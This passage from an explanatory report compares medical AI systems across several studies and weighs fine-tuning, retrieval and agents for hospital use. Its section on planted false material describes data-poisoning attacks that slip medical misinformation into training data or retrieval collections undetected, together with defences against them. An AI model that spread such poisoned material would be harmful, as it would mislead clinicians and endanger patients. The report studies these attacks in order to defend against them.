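| OpenEvidence | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, scored 3.27 on the clinicians' questions, about the same as the two products. Raters often disagreed by one step about an answer, but all 12 ranked the three frontier models above the two products.

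The systems did not differ significantly in their rates of harmful content or hallucination. But with only 100 questions, the study could easily miss a real difference, such as 3% of answers versus 6%.

OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues suggest its weakness was communication, not knowledge. To examine this, they categorized the notes raters had left on low-scoring answers. In these notes, raters mentioned factual errors 4 times for OpenEvidence, about as often as for GPT-5.2 and Claude (3 each). But they mentioned disorganized answers 13 times, incomplete content 15 times and missing safety information 12 times. They mentioned missing safety information at most 4 times for any frontier model, so OpenEvidence's problem wasn't only style. The notes were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, so these counts are only a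 rough guide.

UpToDate refused 19% of the clinicians' questions, while the frontier models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%. The researchers set refusals aside when they sorted the notes on low-scoring answers, which suggests raters had given refusals low scores. If so, UpToDate's low average partly reflects questions it didn't answer.

### The dispute over the study

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company raised some of the objections, and the journal's reviewers raised others.

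MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the frontier models may have trained on their questions. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is partly why they added the clinicians' questions, which had never been public. UpToDate objects that this set is small and that others can't reproduce the test. The researchers published the rating guide and some example questions, but not the full set.

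The HealthBench scores have further problems. OpenAI made the test, and its model GPT-4.1 did all the grading in the first version. For the final version, the researchers graded by majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models they were testing. A reviewer called this an improvement but still circular, and the researchers agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence.

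The products may also have been at a disadvantage because of how the researchers tested them. Neither product had a public programming interface (API), so the researchers typed questions into the products' websites by hand, but they queried the frontier models through APIs. They also updated the frontier models between drafts, while the products' MedQA and HealthBench answers dated from September to November 2025. For the clinicians' questions, the researchers collected new answers from the products in February 2026.

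Style could have influenced the clinicians' ratings too. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, told Spichak that frontier models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. One reviewer suggested making the answers similar in length or format. Vishwanath and colleagues declined because doctors have to use the answers as they come, and a disorganized answer is a real drawback. That is a good reason if the aim is to choose a product, but differences in style make it harder to tell which system has better medical knowledge.

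OpenEvidence also alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest. It claims that the researchers had asked for API access for a competing in-house system, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that the team stands by the study and disclosed relevant interests as their institution and the journal require. A conflict of interest wouldn't by itself explain the ratings, since the raters didn't know which system had written each answer.

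None of these arguments settles whether retrieval helps, because the study didn't compare systems with and without it. The frontier models could search the web in every test, so retrieval was available on both sides. The study compared whole systems that differed in their language models, sources, hidden instructions and writing style.

The companies don't disclose enough to separate these factors. Spichak calls OpenEvidence a language model trained on medical literature, while the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes retrieval from selected sources. It may do both. If it runs on an older or smaller language model than GPT-5.2, it could do worse even with an excellent search. Only the company can measure what the search contributes, because that requires turning it off and asking the same questions again.

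### A study that favours OpenEvidence

A second comparison of these systems reached the opposite conclusion within weeks. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. This test was also text-only. 149 US physicians read pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them, and judged which answer was better or whether the two were about equal.

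The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of comparisons on accuracy and lost 14.7%, and the rest were ties. That is a win difference of about 30 points. Averaged over all opponents in the main analysis, the win differences for accuracy were:

| System | Win difference, accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
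| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers have no affiliation with the company. They set the analysis plan in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. Still, only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed the survey, so the raters may not be typical. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts.

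Feng and colleagues checked several possible biases. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 34 points among physicians with accounts and 23 among those without, so familiarity may have helped but can't explain the whole lead. Every system did better when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence still had a win difference of 17 points when its answer was shorter.

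The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement with Vishwanath and colleagues. Doctors may ask a GPT chatbot and OpenEvidence different kinds of questions, and each study favoured the kind of system that its questions came from. But OpenEvidence also came first when Feng and colleagues tested 187 HealthBench questions, with a win difference of 14 points on accuracy. In the earlier study, it had scored 25 points below GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark.

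The different grading methods might explain the different results. Vishwanath and colleagues had AI models grade HealthBench answers against fixed checklists, while Feng and colleagues had specialists compare two answers directly. AI grading doesn't necessarily put OpenEvidence at a disadvantage, though. When Feng and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to three frontier models, the models generally ranked the same system first as the physicians did, although GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The products had also changed between the studies. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API in June 2026, about nine months after Vishwanath and colleagues had collected its HealthBench answers from the website.

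This study can't isolate the effect of retrieval either, because the frontier models could again search the web. The researchers attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customization for doctors. Among physicians who saw both the text and the citations, OpenEvidence's win difference was 36 points for accuracy, 59 for the quality of its sources and 60 for how easy the answer was to check, which suggests that its choice of sources mattered. A product built around selected medical sources may help doctors verify an answer more than it improves the answer.

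### Retrieval products in the NOHARM safety test

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, based their text-only test, NOHARM, on 100 cases in which primary care doctors at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. They also made ten altered versions of each case, changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for how appropriate they were and how much harm a mistake could do.

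A system writes a plan for the patient, and an AI grader compares it with the rated actions. The score is an F1 in which a moderate error counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much. Suppose experts rated three actions as right for the man with emphysema: a chest drain (weight 24), a follow-up X-ray (8) and advice to stop smoking (1). A plan with the drain and the advice but no X-ray has a recall of 25/33, or 76%. A plan with the X-ray and the advice but no drain has a recall of 9/33, or 27%. Inappropriate actions lower precision according to the same weights.

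AMBOSS LiSA, a retrieval product, narrowly led the first version of the test with 62.3%, according to ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed at 59.9%, then the clinical product Glass Health at 59.0% and GPT-5 at 58.3%.

The July 2026 revision is clearer. Its main analysis covers 20 general-purpose and medical language models and four retrieval products. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the four as AMBOSS's own LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. As a group, the retrieval products beat the four best general-purpose models and had the lowest rates of potentially severe errors. Across all systems, these rates ranged from 2.9% (LiSA) to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

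AMBOSS advertised that it had ranked first in the test, and Doximity advertised its lead over OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI* (Mullie, 2026). But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four products, so the results give a hospital little reason to prefer one of them.

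The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Source of the questions | Who judged the answers | Access to products | Did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwanath and colleagues, clinicians' questions | A hospital's GPT chatbot | 12 clinicians, one answer at a time | Website | Frontier models |
| Feng and colleagues | OpenEvidence | 149 physicians, two answers at a time | API | OpenEvidence |
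| Wu and colleagues | Doctors' letters to specialists | AI grader, using physicians' ratings of actions | API | Retrieval products |

NOHARM's questions came from neither kind of system, so it is the more neutral test in that respect. It also supports the complaint about access. Wu and colleagues tested some products by hand on the 100 original cases, and the products always scored lower than they did through the API. The two rounds of testing were at slightly different times, so updates could explain some of the difference. But if using a website lowers scores, Vishwanath and colleagues may have underestimated the products.

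Retrieval is only one possible reason for the products' lead in NOHARM. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, so a system can do well by writing a more complete plan. When Wu and colleagues added instructions to be complete, the general-purpose models improved and the retrieval products got worse. They think the products already have carefully written hidden instructions. The products still stayed ahead, so such instructions don't explain the whole lead.

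Other features could explain the rest. According to Mullie, Doximity Ask searches an index of publications and guidelines that the company updates daily. It also uses medical calculators, breaks complex cases into steps and improves through corrections from physicians. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models scored higher when a strong second model reviewed their plans, so a product with a hidden review step could gain in the same way. Any of these features might also explain why the retrieval products' scores fell less when irrelevant details of a case changed.

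Wu and colleagues also tested how scores would be affected if a developer misused the 30% of cases they had published with the experts' ratings. They fine-tuned MedGemma 1.5 4B on those cases with LoRA. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, they put the same cases and the recommended actions in the prompt, much as a retrieval system might. Both models then scored almost perfectly on the published cases but clearly lower on the 70% they hadn't seen, so neither method gave the models the same skill with new patients.

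## What each remedy costs and risks

None of these comparisons gives a hospital a clear winner on accuracy, so upkeep, cost, privacy and safety may decide the choice.

### When a guideline changes

With retrieval, someone replaces the old guideline in the collection with the new one and updates the search index, which takes very little computing. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), which used non-medical documents, reports that indexing with BM25 takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

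However, a model may not apply a new guideline even when it is in the prompt. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revised recommendations, using only text. Each model received the old recommendation and the relevant part of the new guideline, and had to give the current advice. GPT-5 graded the answers. The table shows percentages.

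| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9 | 81.9 | 53.8 |

In the last column, an answer fails if it leaves out even a minor detail. But two clinicians who checked 300 answers judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong. An equivalent error for the man with emphysema would be to say that the 2023 guideline allows observation without adding that this applies only to patients with no lung disease. Outdated advice was less common. Qwen3-4B kept it in 5.9% of its answers, and in 4.3% when instructed to prioritize the new evidence.

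Updating by fine-tuning takes more work. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested it on cancer guidelines, again with text only. They prompted Qwen3-4B to accept or reject each current recommendation and kept the ones it rejected. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn these into training questions, and clinicians reviewed a tenth of each batch until the quality stabilized. The researchers then compared fine-tuning on four question formats with retrieval and with knowledge editing, which tries to change single facts in a model. They tested each version on cancer staging and on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations used to measure broader skill.

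| Update method | Cancer staging, accuracy (%) | HealthBench Professional (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning, best format | 64.8 | 26.3 |
| Fine-tuning, other three formats | 61.5–62.7 | 23.7–25.3 |
| Retrieval, two versions | 59.6–60.0 | 17.7–19.5 |
| Knowledge editing, two versions | 57.9–63.8 | 8.7–9.9 |

Fine-tuning did surprisingly well here, since updating is supposed to be retrieval's strength. The model is small, though, and small models often struggle to use retrieved text. The training questions also all described patients, which gave the model practice at applying the rules. Retrieval's losses on HealthBench Professional may come from adding passages to conversations that didn't need them. A hospital could avoid this by searching only when a question calls for it.

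Tests go out of date too. The best fine-tuned model's score on an older set of lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, because the answer key was largely based on outdated guidelines. A hospital that updates its model but not its test could mistake an improvement for a decline.

### Computing, data and delay

The training run itself can be cheap. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on about 534,000 text-only examples. Training took less than three and a half hours on 64 graphics processors, or 219 processor-hours, which would cost about $660 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour.

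Making the data is harder. A large language model wrote most of the questions, and four clinicians helped rewrite its instructions. A clinician audited 60 items from an early version and rejected 10. A model that has to read scans also needs labelled images.

Retrieval and agents need little preparation but cost more for every question. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) measured this with DeepSeek-V3.1 on MedQA, which is text-only:

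| Method | Seconds per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 2.5 | 714 |
| Single-pass retrieval | 3.2 | 2,265 |
| Repeated search, fixed number of rounds | 8.8 | 21,517 |
| Repeated search, stops when it has enough evidence | 9.5 | 19,488 |

The fixed-round version used 30 times as many tokens as the model alone but scored slightly lower, so using more tokens doesn't always improve results.

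Suppose tokens cost $1 per million and a hospital asks 1,000 questions a day. The search loop in the last row adds about 18,800 tokens to each question, or $19 a day. After five weeks, the hospital has spent as much on the search loop as the training run cost. Fine-tuning would cost more than this comparison shows, because it leaves out the clinicians' time and the further training runs that a later guideline would require.

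Delays vary widely with the setup. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), another text-only study, 7-billion-parameter models on one graphics processor took 4.5 to 4.8 seconds with ordinary retrieval and 7.3 to 8.1 with repeated search. Wind and colleagues' radiology loop took more than five minutes on average. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) describes a system that explains checkup results in text. Running several agents at once instead of using one doubled its cost per question, from about 1 cent to 2, but took only 1.31 times as long. An extra five seconds makes no difference to a routine report, but several minutes could matter in an emergency.

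### Keeping patient data in the hospital

Whether patient data leave the hospital depends more on where the model runs than on which remedy the hospital uses. A hospital can fine-tune a downloadable model, connect it to a document collection and run it as an agent, all on its own machines. With a closed frontier model, it normally has to send patients' X-rays and records to an outside company.

Each remedy can also expose patient information. Models can memorize parts of their training text, so a hospital that shares a model fine-tuned on its records may also share patient details. A collection of past cases used for retrieval contains readable patient information too, but staff can restrict access to it and delete one patient's file, whereas they can't delete one patient from a model's weights. An agent that searches the web may reveal details of the case in its search terms, even if the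 model runs locally.

Running a model locally usually means using a weaker one, though better software can make up some of the difference. *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (2026) describes an agent that works with health records and uses no images. With the paper's method, the downloadable Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 71.3% of tasks correctly on the first attempt, up from 48.0%.

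### Whether a clinician can check the source

Fine-tuning gives a clinician no source to check, because the model answers from its weights and not from a retrieved document. It can still generate references, but they are unreliable. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a test on intensive care for brain conditions, 27% of a GPT model's references and 50% of Grok's were to publications that don't exist. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports fully correct bibliographic details in 49% of that model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines. These two studies and the other citation studies below are text-only.

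Retrieval mostly prevents invented references. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, on surgery for a birth defect, found that all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were real and traceable, compared with 5 of 33 for ChatGPT-4o. Of ChatGPT-4o's other 28, 5 were fabricated and most of the rest mentioned a guideline without enough detail to find it.

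A model may cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested newer models as search agents on general, non-medical questions. For the 11 frontier models, more than 94% of the links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

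When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. Their method is strict because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have drawn from that source. This could lower the scores of longer reports more, but a drop to 17% is hard to explain by the counting rule alone.

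Agents can also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that two research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent but 3.5% for OpenAI's, so the problem seems to lie in how developers build an agent rather than in repeated search itself.

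When a model answers a question about an image, even a perfect citation can support only the general medical facts in the answer, not the model's reading of the image. A doctor still has to look at the X-ray to confirm that a patient's lung has collapsed.

### Lost skills and degraded images

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it used to do well. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested two medical models made from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On average over three general, text-only tests, MedGemma scored 1.9 points below the base model, and their own model scored 6.5 points below it. Nearly all of their model's loss came from one test of following explicit instructions, such as a required format, where it scored 54.7%, compared with 74.7% for the base model and 73.4% for MedGemma. A hospital would notice such a loss quickly if its software expects answers in a fixed format.

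The loss isn't inevitable. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found none in German clinical language models, some of which improved slightly on general tests. The training recipe evidently matters a lot. The loss in following instructions shrank by about a third when Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a different model write the training answers for two other base models.

Fine-tuning a vision-language model on one kind of medical question can make it forget another, and retrieval can prevent some of that loss. In *ECSA*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on five sets of image questions in turn. By the end, accuracy on the earlier sets had fallen by about a third. The loss was smaller when the model could also look up stored examples from earlier training, though the paper gives it as 13.5% in one place and 18.5% in another.

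Poor image quality is another risk. Patients move, bedside X-rays come out too dark, and software compresses files. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) degraded medical images in 40 ways and tested five vision-language models. Before testing the medical models on drawing a box around a region, they fine-tuned them with LoRA. On this task, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on degraded ones, and MedGemma 1.5's fell from 69.2% to 29.0%.

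These figures don't prove that fine-tuning made the models fragile. General-purpose models without fine-tuning located at most 10% of the regions even on clean images, so their scores could fall by at most 10 points. On ordinary image questions, where no model had extra fine-tuning, MedGemma's score fell by only 3.1 points, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by 36.1 points, from 67.0% to about 31%.

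Better evidence comes from two models that outline structures in images but don't process language, which Cui and colleagues fine-tuned in several ways. With LoRA, degraded images reduced the overlap with the correct outline by 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.025 when all the weights were trained. If vision-language models behave the same way, the cheapest form of fine-tuning is also the most affected by bad images. Cui and colleagues didn't test retrieval or agents, but blur is also a problem for a search that starts from an X-ray.

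### Planted false material

Someone could also plant false medical claims where a model will learn or retrieve them. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on text-only models by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful statements, with an increase of 4.8% according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. They did as well as clean models on standard medical tests, so a hospital couldn't detect the problem from test scores.

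The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* points out that experts can't realistically read everything in a large training set. A hospital can inspect its own fine-tuning data, which are far smaller, but the fine-tuned model inherits any flaws in the base model. Alber and colleagues' remedy is a program that checks models' statements against a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

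*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that false entries in a document collection can also lower diagnostic accuracy in systems that retrieve both images and text. These entries are much easier to fix than false material in a model's weights, because staff can trace a bad answer to the passage behind it and delete that passage, while fixing the weights may require retraining. A small collection that only named staff can change is also easier to protect than an agent's access to the open web.

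### Changing the weights or the documents of a medical device

Medical-device rules affect how fast a hospital can use an update. Under US law, software that analyses medical images, such as an X-ray reader, is a medical device. Some software that only advises clinicians on the basis of text is exempt if clinicians can independently review the reasons for its advice. A guideline search with visible sources could therefore be exempt.

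Once a device is on the market, its maker needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Fine-tuning will often require one, because new weights can alter any answer. The rule does not mention weights or documents, so replacing a guideline that the model retrieves could also require a review if the new text changes which patients get a chest drain.

Since 2022, the law has also let makers get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how each will be tested. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. A plan could include both yearly retraining and guideline replacement. The maker would have to recheck every finding the model reports after retraining, but after replacing a guideline it could concentrate on questions that retrieve that document.

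### One hospital with three needs

Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads its chest X-rays, follows this year's guideline on collapsed lungs and runs on the hospital's own machines. Running locally rules out closed frontier models. The hospital might use Lingshu-7B to read the X-rays and MedGemma-27B to write the advice. At two bytes per parameter, the two models need roughly 70 gigabytes of memory, which just fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

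| Need | Remedy | What remains unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Read chest X-rays | Fine-tuning on the hospital's own labelled images | Missed findings, false alarms, poor-quality images |
| Follow this year's guideline | Retrieval from a local collection, with the old guideline deleted | Advice that omits a condition or exception |
| Run on its own machines | Downloadable models | The greater accuracy of frontier models |

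The hospital can use a fixed procedure instead of an agent for this. The procedure runs Lingshu on every X-ray and, if Lingshu reports a collapse, searches the guideline using that finding and the patient's record. It is also faster than an agent's search loop.

Fine-tuning on the hospital's own images is probably unavoidable. Kale and Bajwa measured two sets of rates for Lingshu. In the better set, it detected 86% of collapsed lungs and raised false alarms on 25% of the other X-rays. If 10 of every 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, those rates would mean about 9 correct alerts and 248 false ones. The training images should include bedside X-rays of ordinary quality. They should also include untreated patients, so that the model doesn't learn to detect the chest drain instead of the collapse.

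Errors also add up along the way. Suppose Lingshu finds 86% of collapses, the search returns the right passage 90% of the time (an assumed figure), and MedGemma's advice is correct 82.6% of the time, as in Zeng and colleagues' test. If the errors are independent, all three steps succeed for

0.86 × 0.90 × 0.826 = 64%

of patients with a collapsed lung. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different tests and a model can sometimes give the right advice without the right passage.

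The doctor can catch some of the remaining errors by comparing the advice with the retrieved passage, but not the 14% of collapsed lungs that Lingshu misses. For those patients the system never searches the guideline, so the doctor sees only a report that the lungs look normal.
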